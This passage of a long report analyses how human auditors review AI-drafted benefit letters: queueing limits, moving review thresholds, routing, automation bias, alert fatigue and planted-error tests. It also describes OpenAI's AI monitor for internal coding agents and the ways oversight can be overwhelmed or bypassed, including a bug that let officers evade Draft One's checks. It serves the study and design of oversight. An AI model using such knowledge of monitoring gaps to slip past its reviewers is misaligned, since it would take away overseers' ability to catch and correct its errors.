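A team that is 97% busy might seem efficient, but its queue would be long and slow to recover. Bartolucci and Vivo use a standard result from queueing theory, the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula:

average wait = ρ ÷ (1 − ρ) × (1 + v) ÷ 2 × s

Here ρ is the share of capacity in use and s is the time the whole team needs per review. For the agency, s is eight hours divided by 400, or 1.2 minutes. The variability of review times, v, is the square of their standard deviation divided by the square of their average. If the standard deviation equals the average, v is 1 and the middle term disappears.

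| Reviews needed a day | Share of capacity | Average wait | Time to clear 100 extra alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 318 | 80% | 5 minutes | 1.2 days |
| 360 | 90% | 11 minutes | 2.5 days |
| 380 | 95% | 23 minutes | 5 days |
| 396 | 99% | 2 hours | 25 days |
| 427 | 107% | Grows without limit | Never |

Going from 318 reviews a day to 396 adds about a quarter to the work and makes the wait about 25 times as long. Alerts come in bursts, and auditors can clear the backlog from a burst only with spare capacity, which falls from 82 reviews a day to four (last column).

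Uneven review times make the wait longer. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's examples, staff take an hour on average to do a task by hand, with little variation. With AI drafts, the average falls to 51 minutes, but most tasks take 30 minutes and a few need long repairs. The queue is still longer with AI drafts, unless the team working by hand would have been busy more than 76% of the time.

The formula assumes that alerts arrive at random through the day. If the agency's system drafts all its letters overnight, 318 reviews will be waiting at nine in the morning, and the auditors will finish the last one at about 3.20 in the afternoon. Most alerts will wait for hours, even at 80% of capacity, and the order in which auditors review them will matter more than the average wait.

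*SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing AI agents, uses a related formula for several reviewers working in parallel. Waits rise just as sharply near full capacity, so whoever writes the routing rule has to know how many reviewers there are. The framework connects this to the AI Act's requirement for effective human oversight, since an operator who isn't free when an alert arrives can't provide that oversight. On that view, auditors can measure the queue to test a claim that a human is "in the loop".

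### When the number of outputs keeps growing

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, offers a simpler capacity model. Proper review is possible only if:

V × L ≤ C

V is the number of outputs that need review, L is the reviewer time each one takes at the required depth, and C is the reviewer time available. The agency has 4,800 reviewer minutes a day. The stricter threshold with random audits needs 318 × 12 = 3,816 minutes, while the looser one needs 5,124, which is more than the agency has.

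Naito's main argument concerns growth. If the workload grows by a fixed percentage each year and staff numbers grow by a fixed amount, the workload eventually overtakes them. With no new staff, the time left is:

years = ln(C ÷ workload) ÷ ln(1 + growth rate)

At 30% growth a year, the agency's 3,816 minutes would pass 4,800 in about ten and a half months. Doubling the number of auditors would delay this by only 2.6 years. Naito groups a stricter threshold with hiring because it lowers the workload once but does not change its growth rate. Moving from the looser threshold to the stricter one would give the benefits agency about 13 more months.

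Naito proposes limiting submissions. An institution would cap the hours its reviewers spend, restrict how many documents each verified person may submit, and make unusually large submissions wait longer. It would judge size by counting features such as pages and references, without assessing the content. In simulations, the full scheme delayed overload by a median of three years compared with strengthening review alone.

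That result depends heavily on assumptions. The simulated volume grew by 10–27% a year and the time per item by 10–40%, and Naito says no direct evidence supports the range for time per item. If people learned to get around the size score within about six years, the scheme lasted longer than ordinary hiring in fewer than half of the simulations. If the time per item didn't grow, the limit on submissions was enough by itself for the full 30 years. Naito describes the capacity inequality as an uncalibrated hypothesis.

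The model also fits a benefits agency poorly. It is meant for patent offices, courts and journals, where anybody can use AI to submit more. The number of letters the agency sends depends on its caseload, and Naito excludes work whose volume the institution controls. Appeals and complaints fit better, since claimants can use AI to write those.

The inequality makes two further assumptions that matter even where volume is growing. It allows a team to be busy 100% of the time, but random arrivals would then make the queue grow without limit, so a practical target has to be lower. It also assumes that the required depth fixes the time per item, but hurried reviewers can spend less. Naito cites research on patent examiners whose promotions reduced the hours they had for each application. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. An agency could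 likewise satisfy V × L ≤ C on paper by letting its auditors read faster.

Naito's design caps reviewers' hours. When the hours run out, reviewers stop and carry the remaining work over, so managers can see the overload as a backlog. The agency could set its cap by comparing each auditor's daily workload with later reversals of that auditor's decisions, and keeping it below the workload at which mistakes begin to rise.

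### Moving the threshold with the queue

A fixed threshold wastes auditors' time on quiet days and overwhelms them on busy ones. **Learning to defer** methods use past cases to train software to decide when to accept a model's output and when to send it to a person. Older methods sent people the outputs the model was least confident about. Learning to defer also estimates whether a person would do better, because there is little point in sending auditors the kinds of cases they usually get wrong.

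Most of these methods assign a fixed penalty to each human review. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, argue that this is wrong for a team of fixed size, because each case sent to a person delays every case behind it. They prove that in their model the best threshold rises as the backlog grows. It falls when the AI becomes less reliable, because the same risk score then means a greater chance of error.

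These two adjustments conflict when an AI system deteriorates, because errors and alerts increase together. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's examples, risky drafts become more common and reviewers' time becomes scarcer, so the threshold that makes the best use of their time rises from a 10.6% chance of error to 32.9%. Drafts with a 20% chance of error, which reviewers would previously have checked, now go out unread.

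Wang and Rachev also show that when workload and unreliability are too high in combination, no threshold can both meet a safety standard and keep the queue from growing without limit. The benefits agency would reach that point if 1,000 of its letters a day were wrong. Even if all 400 daily reviews found an error, 600 faulty letters would still go out each day. The agency would have to stop the drafting system, or hold its letters until engineers repaired the system.

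Software can use the queue to estimate the harm caused by delay. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, studied social media platforms, where the number of posts and reviewers changes through the day. Their method weights the harm that reviewing a post could prevent, and sends the post to a person only if the weighted harm is at least as large as the number of similar posts already waiting. When a reviewer becomes free, the method picks the type of post with the longest queue, adjusted for how quickly people can review that type. In simulations with changing workloads, the method did substantially better than rules that ignored the queue.

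The system gets feedback on whether an output was right only when a person reviews it. If early results make one kind of letter look safe when it isn't, the software may stop sending it to auditors, who would then never catch the mistake. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, address this with a method that starts by treating every confidence level as unreliable, which sends more cases to people, and relaxes that assumption as reviews accumulate.

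One test of a review policy used two sets of maths problems and one set of medical exam questions. Small Qwen models answered each question 20 times, and the share of matching answers served as the confidence score. The penalty was 1 point for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review and 0.03 per round for each waiting case. In each round, one question arrived and a simulated expert had a 35% chance of finishing a review. With these penalties, the best policy sends an answer for review only if its chance of being wrong is above about 31%. The review penalty alone would put the threshold at 25%, and the waiting penalty accounts for the rest. The threshold rises further as the queue fills.

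On the medical questions, the share of matching answers was a poor guide to correctness. Even when all 20 answers agreed, the two models were right only 79% and 68% of the time. Measured against the best possible policy, a policy that took this score at face value lost 20 to 65 times as much as the strongest version of the learning method. On the maths problems, where the score was more informative, the face-value policy was competitive. An agency with well-calibrated detectors may therefore gain little from learning during operation. The experiment assumed that the expert is always right, which makes sending a case to a person look better than it is.

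When the agency has several auditors, the software can also choose among them. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to do this for fraud alerts. One model estimated the chance of fraud, and another estimated how likely each analyst was to judge the case correctly. An optimiser then assigned cases in batches, with a limit on each analyst's workload so that the best analyst didn't get every case. The method reduced the cost of wrong decisions by 8.4% on average compared with other approaches, but it was tested on simulated analysts, in teams of nine.

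The workload limits can also account for fatigue. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) describes a system that counts the cases a person has already handled, allows for changes in performance as the count rises, and keeps the total between set limits. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) reports that most methods still learn from a fixed collection of past cases, so they can't detect during operation that an auditor has improved or a new type of letter has appeared.

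With a moving threshold, the benefits agency could treat two claimants with identical letters differently because one letter was drafted on a quiet day and the other on a busy day. These models leave out that drawback. The agency should limit how far the threshold can move, keep it fixed for Critical errors, and record the current value with each letter. It should also find out why a day is busy before raising the threshold. If auditors are upholding a larger share of alerts than usual, the drafting system has probably got worse, and the agency should lower the threshold.

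### Routing alerts

Once an alert passes the threshold, its level determines what happens next. The benefits agency might use these rules:

| Alert level | Review within | Hold the letter? | Who reviews it | If the deadline passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 hours | Yes | An auditor trained in that benefit who can withdraw the letter | The duty manager reassigns it |
| 2 | 1 working day | Yes | An auditor trained in that benefit | It joins the Level 1 queue |
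| 3 | 3 working days | No | Any authorised auditor | It joins the Level 2 queue |
| 4 | 1 month | No | Any authorised auditor, in batches | An auditor reads a sample |

**Holding a letter** is worthwhile when sending it before review would do more expected harm than delaying it. About three alerts in four are false, so most held letters will be correct, and delay can hurt those claimants, for example when the letter confirms an emergency payment. If only the amount is in doubt, the agency can pay the undisputed part and hold the rest. When a deadline passes, the software should pass a held letter to someone else and never release it automatically. Otherwise the agency would approve letters simply because its auditors were busy.

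**Matching alerts to expertise** improves decisions but can lengthen queues. Suppose the agency splits its ten auditors into a housing team and a disability team of five each. If the 318 daily reviews divide evenly, the average wait rises from about 5 minutes to 9, because neither team can help the other. If 60% of the reviews concern housing, the housing team is busy 95% of the time and its average wait is 50 minutes, while the disability team's is 4 minutes. Training a few auditors in both subjects would remove most of the added waiting. Lykouris and Weng reach a similar conclusion about content moderation. They group posts that take about the same time to review, because a separate queue for every type would clog the system.

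When routing alerts, an auditor's authority matters as much as their expertise. An auditor may recognise that a refusal is wrong but lack the legal power to reverse it, so the claimant has to wait again for someone who can. Sending such alerts straight to a senior auditor avoids this second wait.

**Escalation** covers the remaining cases, such as an unclear point of law, two auditors who disagree, or a defect that may affect thousands of letters. It creates a second queue with its own capacity. If auditors escalate 10% of 318 reviews, a senior colleague who can handle 40 a day gets 32. If the rate rises to 13%, the senior colleague gets 41 and starts to fall behind, even though the first queue shows no backlog. The agency should therefore measure the waiting time from the original alert to the final decision.

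**Low-level alerts** can wait indefinitely if auditors always take the most urgent alert first. Under the looser threshold, an auditor becomes free about every 1.2 minutes, so a Level 1 alert rarely waits long even though the total queue is growing. The backlog builds up entirely in Level 4. If 57 Level 4 alerts arrive each day and the auditors have time for 30, then 540 are waiting after 20 working days, and a new one at the back of the queue will wait 18 working days (540 ÷ 30).

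Moving old alerts up a level keeps them from being forgotten, but it doesn't create more reviewing time. If the team stays overloaded, the promoted alerts delay newer ones, and Level 1 eventually fills with old misspellings. So in the table, Level 3 alerts move up, but auditors check only a sample of expired Level 4 alerts. If an auditor reads 30 expired alerts and finds nothing that matters, the agency can close the rest and log them as "unreviewed". Logging them as "cleared" would later train the detectors to treat those letters as correct. If the sample contains serious errors, the severity score was wrong and the whole batch needs another look.

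### Two systems in use

*Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes a system that the security company Sophos has run on a large scale. The system learned from the decisions of Sophos's security analysts. For each new alert, it uses how analysts handled similar alerts over the past day, week and month to estimate the probability that they would open an investigation. It closes alerts whose probability is below a threshold and ranks the rest.

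Over six months AACT processed about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61% of them, which left about 1.2 million for people. Sophos continually sends analysts a sample of alerts that AACT would have closed, drawn from every category. From these checks Sophos estimates that AACT closed 1.36% of the alerts that deserved investigation, or less than one a week for each customer.

Sophos sets the threshold by deciding what miss rate it can accept. This is easier than putting a price on harm, but it gives every miss the same weight. A benefits agency that accepted a 1.36% miss rate overall could find that the missed alerts were mostly wrongful refusals, so it should set a separate limit for each severity level.

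Missing a single alert is also less risky in security than with benefit letters, because an intruder usually sets off several. In all but two cases, the attacks behind the alerts AACT missed triggered other alerts that the system kept open. A faulty benefit letter may produce only one alert, and if the software closes that alert, the letter goes to the claimant. AACT missed the two incidents because it learns from analysts' labels, and analysts had labelled earlier alerts wrongly. Sophos removes automatically closed alerts from the training data so that AACT doesn't also learn from its own mistakes.

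OpenAI sends people a far smaller share of the work when it monitors its internal coding agents. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) reports that an AI monitor covered tens of millions of agent sessions in five months. The monitor raised no highest-severity alerts from real use and about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate tests. A small team could investigate every moderate alert at that rate, which is roughly seven a day.

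The monitor assigns a category and a severity level within 30 minutes of the end of a session, and the human investigation comes afterwards. A benefits agency that promises to review Level 1 alerts within two hours should count the time from when the AI system finishes the letter, because a detector that takes 30 minutes uses a quarter of it before the review can start.

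## How well human auditors judge alerts

The break-even rule assumed that auditors catch 80% of the errors that reach them. At that rate, the benefits agency's auditors correct 56 of the 70 wrong letters that the detector flags each day and approve the other 14 by mistake. Another 30 wrong letters never reach them, so 44 go out. A lower catch rate quickly undoes the detector's work:

| Share of errors auditors catch | Corrected | Approved by mistake | Wrong letters sent, including 30 never flagged |
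|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 56 | 14 | 44 |
| 60% | 42 | 28 | 58 |
| 44% | 31 | 39 | 69 |
| 31% | 22 | 48 | 78 |

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of payment errors in the US food assistance programme, also starts from 80%. It combines AI flags with ordinary review of unflagged cases, and finds that this works less well when reviewers fail to correct a flagged error than when the AI misses one. Ordinary review can still catch an error the AI missed, but nobody checks a flagged case again. The benefits agency's random audit should therefore still include letters that an auditor has cleared.

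The 80% is an assumption in both cases. Experiments on people checking AI outputs have found much lower rates for some kinds of error, including the two lowest rates in the table.

### Automation bias

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises human factors research on two forms of automation bias. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, as when an auditor changes a correct letter because a detector flagged it. They make errors of omission when they overlook a problem because the machine didn't point it out. For example, an auditor might fix the payment that the alert mentions but not notice that the letter also lacks an appeal deadline.

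Much of the early evidence comes from aviation. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a 1999 study by Skitka and colleagues found that flight crews followed automated recommendations they wouldn't have made themselves and cross-checked less when automation was present.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, ran an experiment that comes closer to an auditor's job. They had 2,784 people in the United States check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. The researchers had in fact written the figures themselves, so they controlled the errors. Each person saw ten tables and marked each figure as correct or incorrect. The catch rate depended heavily on the type of error:

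| Error in the figure | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Misspelt, such as two digits confused | 82% |
| Taken from the wrong year or category | About 77% |
| Breaks the rules for what counts | 31% |

Every screen showed the rules at the bottom. At the benefits agency, a missing zero resembles the first type of error and last year's income limit resembles the third, so a single catch rate for all letters would hide a large difference between the two.

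Poor understanding of the rules probably explains much of that 31%, and the experiment had no comparison group that worked without the AI's suggestion. Two other results point more directly to automation bias. People who had expressed favourable views of AI in a survey a week earlier overlooked more errors than sceptics did. People who had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected one also overlooked more errors, but they rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was about the same as the others' (68% against 66%). A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no clear difference.

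Auditors at the agency must correct the letters they reject, so approving a doubtful letter saves them work. The agency could let them reject a letter with one click and pass it to a colleague to correct. On this evidence, the auditors would then catch more errors but also reject more sound letters.

Experts also misjudge AI outputs. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI system that assesses teaching videos, researchers planted errors among the system's outputs and asked experts to rate their agreement with each one. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly disagreed with 10% of the correct outputs. At those rates, the agency's auditors would fix 31 wrong letters a day and challenge about 20 of the 198 correct ones.

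Other studies have found less automation bias, or none. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that didn't. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or knowledge, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that didn't find the bias used experts on tasks from their own field, and studies that did find it in such experts found much less. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also describes the bias as persisting with new AI tools but varying with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

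Doctors have done well in some tests. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, an audit of 50 AI drafts found one with invented content, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Six doctors worked from that draft, and all but the least experienced removed the passage. One error is too few to establish a catch rate, though doctors could check this one against the patient's record. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in health care, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%.

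According to the same review, omissions are especially hard to spot because the reader has to recognise what is absent. Fox and colleagues found that AI judges also struggle to spot them. An AI judge may therefore miss that a letter lacks an appeal deadline, and an auditor who receives the letter for some other reason may miss it too.

### Fatigue from false alerts

**Alert fatigue**, which psychologists also call the cry-wolf effect, is the tendency to respond more slowly, or not at all, after many false alerts. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* attributes it to low alarm thresholds. Safety engineers set thresholds low to miss as few dangers as possible, so most alarms turn out to be false and the people who hear them lose trust.

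In the 2007 experiment reported in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, student pilots did a tracking task that resembled flying while an alert system warned them of nearby aircraft. As the researchers made the system more prone to false alerts, the pilots complied with it less and their tracking improved. They seem to have shifted their attention to tracking, where it was more useful. This is sensible when alerts are false, but not when one is real.

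Air traffic control provides a large natural test of how people judge alerts, because many of the alerts controllers receive are unnecessary. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated that 62% of the conflict alerts at US centres handling aircraft en route were nuisances. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) describes an extreme case in West African airspace, where experts judged 313 of 315 alerts over 11 months to be false.

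Air traffic controllers can keep responding to true alerts even when many alerts are false. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar tracks around 497 alerts at five US facilities and found that 47% of the alerts were false. Facilities with more false alerts had no more missed or late responses to true ones, and no more cases of aircraft getting too close to each other. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver* cites some driving-simulator studies in which false alarms reduced compliance and others in which they made little difference.

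The air traffic controllers were already watching the radar, so they could judge each alert against what they knew. An auditor knows nothing about a claimant before opening the file. The agency's alerts are also false more often, at about 74% compared with 47% in the study of controllers. The agency therefore has more reason to worry than an air traffic centre does.

Fatigue would probably affect some alerts more than others. Within weeks, auditors will notice that most alerts raised only by the AI judge are false. If they begin to skim the judge's alerts, they could miss up to 30 of the 70 errors that the detector finds, including the legal mistakes that no rule covers. The agency can check for this by comparing auditors' catch rates across detectors.

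### Missing what is rare

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even in the same images. Researchers call this the **low-prevalence effect** and have documented it in radiology and airport screening.

In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) measured how well students sorted pictures of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. The researchers told the students in advance what share of the pictures would be cancerous. When the share was 10%, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average. As the share rose, they missed fewer and raised more false alarms.

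Asking more people usually helps, but here it didn't. If each of three people is right with probability p and they err independently, the majority is right with probability:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

For p = 0.8 this gives 0.896, a clear gain, but for p = 0.489, the students' success rate on cancerous cells, it gives 0.484, a slight loss. Epping and colleagues confirmed the pattern with majority votes of up to seven students. At 10% prevalence, the miss rate rose with group size.

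The agency's alert queue is fairly safe from this effect because 26% of the flagged letters are wrong. Its random audit is much more exposed because only 1% of randomly chosen letters are wrong, so an auditor who reads five a day will see an error about once every 20 working days. If auditors missed half of those errors, the agency would estimate its base rate of errors at 0.5% instead of 1%. Auditors would probably also become worse at finding errors in the alert queue if the drafting system improved until only about 3% of alerts were real errors.

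### Anchoring on the alert level

**Anchoring** means leaning too heavily on the first piece of information. An auditor who first sees "Level 1" may look for reasons to change the letter, while one who first sees "Level 4" may glance at the misspelt street name and approve the rest. The label is easy to misread because a Level 1 alert can still be a probable false alarm, like the possible refusal of disability benefit.

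There is little direct evidence on alert levels, and the closest experiments suggest a modest effect. Beck and colleagues tested whether first impressions last by making the AI's first three figures either all correct or all wrong, and found no meaningful effect on how people judged the next seven. In *EduPanel*, experts who had already rated a video rarely changed their rating after seeing the AI's. They revised 17% of their ratings when the AI was right and 21% when it was wrong, and the researchers counted 17% of the revisions after planted errors as misdirected. The experts often recognised a bad output without changing their own rating.

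Both experiments differ from triage in important ways. People learn about the AI in general from a run of wrong figures, while an alert level applies to the specific letter they are reviewing. The experts also had their own rating to rely on. Beck and colleagues cite earlier work in which anchoring was stronger when people had little time, as auditors do on a busy day.

### Green's argument against relying on overseers

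Governments often respond to worries about automated decisions by promising human oversight. Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) and found two problems. People often can't provide the oversight these policies require, as when police officers trust a face recognition match too much. The policies also make faulty systems look acceptable, because an agency can point to the human overseer instead of showing that its system works.

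Green proposes institutional oversight instead. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and give evidence that its overseers can do their task. The public would review that justification before the agency could adopt the system. More recently, in Hindi (2025), *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?*, he noted that overseers often have tight schedules and many cases.

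The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists wrong assumptions about human oversight, including that overseers have the authority to decide, that they have suitable means of overriding the system, and that people and machines work better together.

A later experiment supports Green. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) had human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations. They were just as likely to follow the AI whether or not it was designed to be fair. Because they were professionals, the result is harder to attribute to bored online workers.

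In a counter-example from Green's own paper, child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, were less likely to follow a risk score when the software had miscalculated it, because they had other information about the family and could tell that something was wrong. While the EU was still debating its AI Act, The Parliament Magazine published a reply to the sceptical view, arguing that oversight can work and that the law should require tests of it, which is close to Green's own demand for evidence.

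The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they have different tasks in mind. An auditor can look up a claimant's payment, but a loan officer can't look up whether an applicant will repay, and no single recommendation reveals that an AI discriminates. Green's argument is weaker for a missing zero than for a disputed judgement about whether someone is fit for work, where the file may support either answer. His point about false reassurance applies to both, since an agency could truthfully announce that a person reviews every flagged letter while 44 wrong letters go out each day.

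### Changing what auditors see

One remedy is to have auditors decide before they see the machine's assessment. The software would show the letter and the file, record the auditor's decision, and only then reveal the alert level and the detector's reason. The auditor could still change the decision, and the log would keep both versions.

*Trusting the Tool* cites research in which such prompts reduced over-reliance on AI. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) draws on related research and adds that people rate interfaces with these prompts less favourably than easier ones, so staff may push to have them removed.

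*What is Human in Judgment* (2026) gives an idea of how much bias remains. Members of the US public and West Point cadets first made an identification themselves, and some then saw AI advice that contradicted it. The rate of switching to wrong advice was 9.0% for the public and 3.9% for the cadets. Everyone judged first, so the experiment can't show how much that step helped. It also couldn't detect errors of omission.

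If the agency hides the detector's reason, the auditor must search the whole letter for a fault that software has already located. The extra time is probably worthwhile for Level 1 and 2 alerts, since the search may turn up a second error, but hardly worth it for Levels 3 and 4. The agency would also have to mix some routine letters into the urgent queue to keep auditors from guessing the level from the two-hour deadline.

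Showing source documents next to the letter makes checking easier, and *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task from scratch. In other settings, explanations can increase over-reliance, presumably because a fluent reason is persuasive. The choice of document also matters, because a payment record shown beside a letter that uses last year's income limit will match the letter's amount and reassure the auditor. To catch the error, the auditor needs to see the current limit and the date it took effect.

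### Second reviews and limits on caseload

A second auditor can check the alerts where an error would do the most harm. Suppose two auditors each miss 20% of errors, and either of them can stop a letter. If their mistakes are unrelated, 4% of errors pass both. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.25, the formula used earlier for pairs of AI models gives 8%, so the agency would still catch 92% of errors, up from 80% with one auditor.

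How the decisions are combined matters as much as getting a second opinion. Majority voting made the students' judgments worse in the blood cell experiment. Letting either auditor stop an output can only reduce misses, but it also adds false alarms. If each auditor wrongly challenges 10% of sound letters, the pair will challenge up to 19% of them, and a senior auditor has to settle the disagreements. The second auditor shouldn't see the first one's decision, because it would act as another anchor.

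Caseload limits have a longer history in airport security. European Union rules allow screeners to inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how performance changes over that time. A newsletter from the Swiss security research centre CASRA (2018) describes a study in which the hit rate of screeners with a high workload began to fall after ten minutes, first dropping by 2% and then falling faster.

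A benefits office shouldn't use the 20-minute rule, because a screener decides in seconds, while an auditor takes about 12 minutes per file, with natural pauses between files. The agency can look for its own limit by comparing catch rates early and late in the day. It shouldn't judge auditors by speed, since Beck and colleagues found almost no correlation between time spent on the task and accuracy, and only a modest link after adjusting for other differences between people.

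### Planted errors

All of these remedies depend on knowing the catch rate. The agency can't measure it from ordinary alerts because it doesn't know which errors its auditors missed, but it can measure it by inserting errors of its own.

Airports test their screeners with **threat image projection**. Software adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag, typically in 1–4% of bags. If the screener reports a threat, the system immediately reveals that the item was fictional, and the screener inspects the bag again without it. The system records every hit and miss. Under European Union rules, screeners who score below a threshold get extra training.

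In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) tested whether these scores are reliable and valid, using about 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. A screener's score needed about 100 images to reach a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation between scores reflects real differences between people and the rest is chance. The images also had to be hard enough that screeners missed more than 10% of them. The scores predicted how the same people did in covert tests, in which auditors tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. This is reassuring because screeners in earlier research had found about a third of such images unrealistic.

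A reliability of 0.7 is enough for a rough first indication. For decisions with consequences for an employee, Buser and colleagues cite recommendations of at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. Their data fit the Spearman–Brown formula, which predicts how reliability grows when a test becomes k times as long:

new reliability = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If reliability is r = 0.7 with 100 images, reaching 0.8 takes about 170 images and reaching 0.9 takes about 390. If the benefits agency plants two errors a day for each auditor, it will have a rough score for each person after 50 working days and a score fit for personnel decisions after about nine months. It will have a score for the whole team much sooner, since the team will receive 400 planted errors in the first 20 working days.

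Some police software has a cruder version of this check. Draft One, made by the US company Axon, uses a language model to write police reports from body camera audio. Stanley (2024) explains in *Police Departments Shouldn’t Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports* that departments can have the software insert silly sentences, such as one about a flying squirrel, to check that officers read the draft. Axon's chief executive conceded that most agencies said they wouldn't use the feature.

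Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) still includes the "obvious errors" safeguard, which prevents an officer from copying or submitting a draft while one of these errors is in it. Departments can also require officers to change a minimum amount of text. The digital rights group EFF (2025) reports that a bug had let officers get around such safeguards at least three times. It also found that the software didn't keep the original drafts, so nobody could check afterwards what officers had corrected. The guide now lists a report on the retention of original drafts.

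Planting an absurd detail, such as a flying squirrel, tests whether an officer has read the text, but an officer who deletes it may still accept a wrong name or an invented threat. Requiring a minimum number of edits is an even weaker test, because an officer can meet it by rewording a sentence. The benefits agency should plant the errors it fears, including outdated income limits, wrongful refusals and missing deadlines, in roughly the proportions found in its own log. It should plant them in copies, so that a missed error can't reach a claimant, and exclude them when it calculates a detector's precision.

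Planted errors may also counter the low-prevalence effect. In a field experiment with 290 people on a commercial labelling platform, Epping and colleagues mixed in pictures with known answers and told people after each one whether they had been right. The share of cancerous pictures among the rest stayed at 20%. When the known-answer pictures had the same share, people missed about 35–40% of the cancerous cells. When half of the known-answer pictures were cancerous, people missed fewer and raised more false alarms.

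Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no helped further. Epping and colleagues averaged nine people's estimates and corrected them against the known answers, using a curve much like the one in Platt scaling. In the group with the 20% share, this reduced misses to about 9%, compared with 28% for nine yes-or-no votes, and kept false alarms near 3%. Correcting each person's estimates without correcting the group's average raised individuals' misses to about 60%. The agency can't get nine opinions per letter, but its auditors could record how sure they are.

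The agency could add 20 planted errors and second reviews of 20 Critical alerts each day. This would raise its daily workload from 318 reviews to 358, about 90% of capacity. If ten of the planted errors went into the random audit, the share of wrong letters in that audit would rise from 1% to about 18%.

### Reading agreement and overturn rates

The rate at which auditors agree with each other and the rate at which they overturn outputs can both look good when review is failing. Many agencies will rely on these two figures, which they already have.

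Take two auditors who each approve 95% of alerts without reading them. They will agree about 90% of the time. Now take two careful auditors who each catch 80% of the errors and wrongly change 1% of the sound letters. They also agree about 90% of the time, because they sometimes catch different errors. Kappa, the measure of agreement beyond chance, separates the two pairs:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

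Kappa is 0 for the careless pair and about 0.71 for the careful one. But it would be perfect for two auditors who used the same outdated table of income limits and missed the same errors. Beck and colleagues similarly warn that agreement can overstate quality when all the reviewers have seen the same AI suggestion. Low agreement doesn't prove carelessness either, since the agency may never have made a rule clear. The agency should have a second auditor review some letters without knowing the first auditor's decision, and it should then read the cases on which the two disagreed.

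The **overturn rate** is the share of alerts for which the auditor corrects or withdraws the output. Four imaginary teams show why it can't stand alone:

| Team | Wrong letters corrected (of 70) | Sound letters changed (of 198) | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 56 | 2 | 22% |
| Chooses at random | 15 | 43 | 22% |
| Over-suspicious | 63 | 40 | 38% |
| Approves almost everything | 7 | 0 | 3% |

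Green likewise argues that frequent overrides of government algorithms don't show that the overrides were right. A very low overturn rate should be investigated, but the auditors may not be at fault. If the drafting system improved until only 10 letters a day were wrong, the careful team's overturn rate would fall from 22% to about 4% with no change in its work. Testing the teams on planted errors and on letters the agency knows to be sound distinguishes them, because it measures misses and false alarms directly.

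Auditors' mistakes also distort the confidence scores, because the agency calibrates them against auditors' decisions. The AI judge's alerts about old income limits are right 14% of the time. If auditors recognise only 31% of the real errors, they will uphold only about 4% of the alerts. Recalibration would then cut the expected harm of such an alert from 14 points to about 4 and move it from Level 2 to Level 3, where the agency no longer holds the letter. The agency can prevent this by dividing the share of alerts that auditors uphold by the share of planted errors of the same type that they catch, which brings the 4% back to 14%.

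## Finding errors that were never flagged

The benefits agency can measure its detector's precision from reviewed alerts, but not its recall, because auditors don't read the 9,732 letters a day that the detector leaves unflagged. Recall could be anywhere from 0.7% (70 ÷ 9,802), if all of those letters were wrong, to 100%, if none were. The alerts would be the same in either case, so the agency needs evidence about the unflagged letters to estimate recall.

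### Learning only from reviewed alerts

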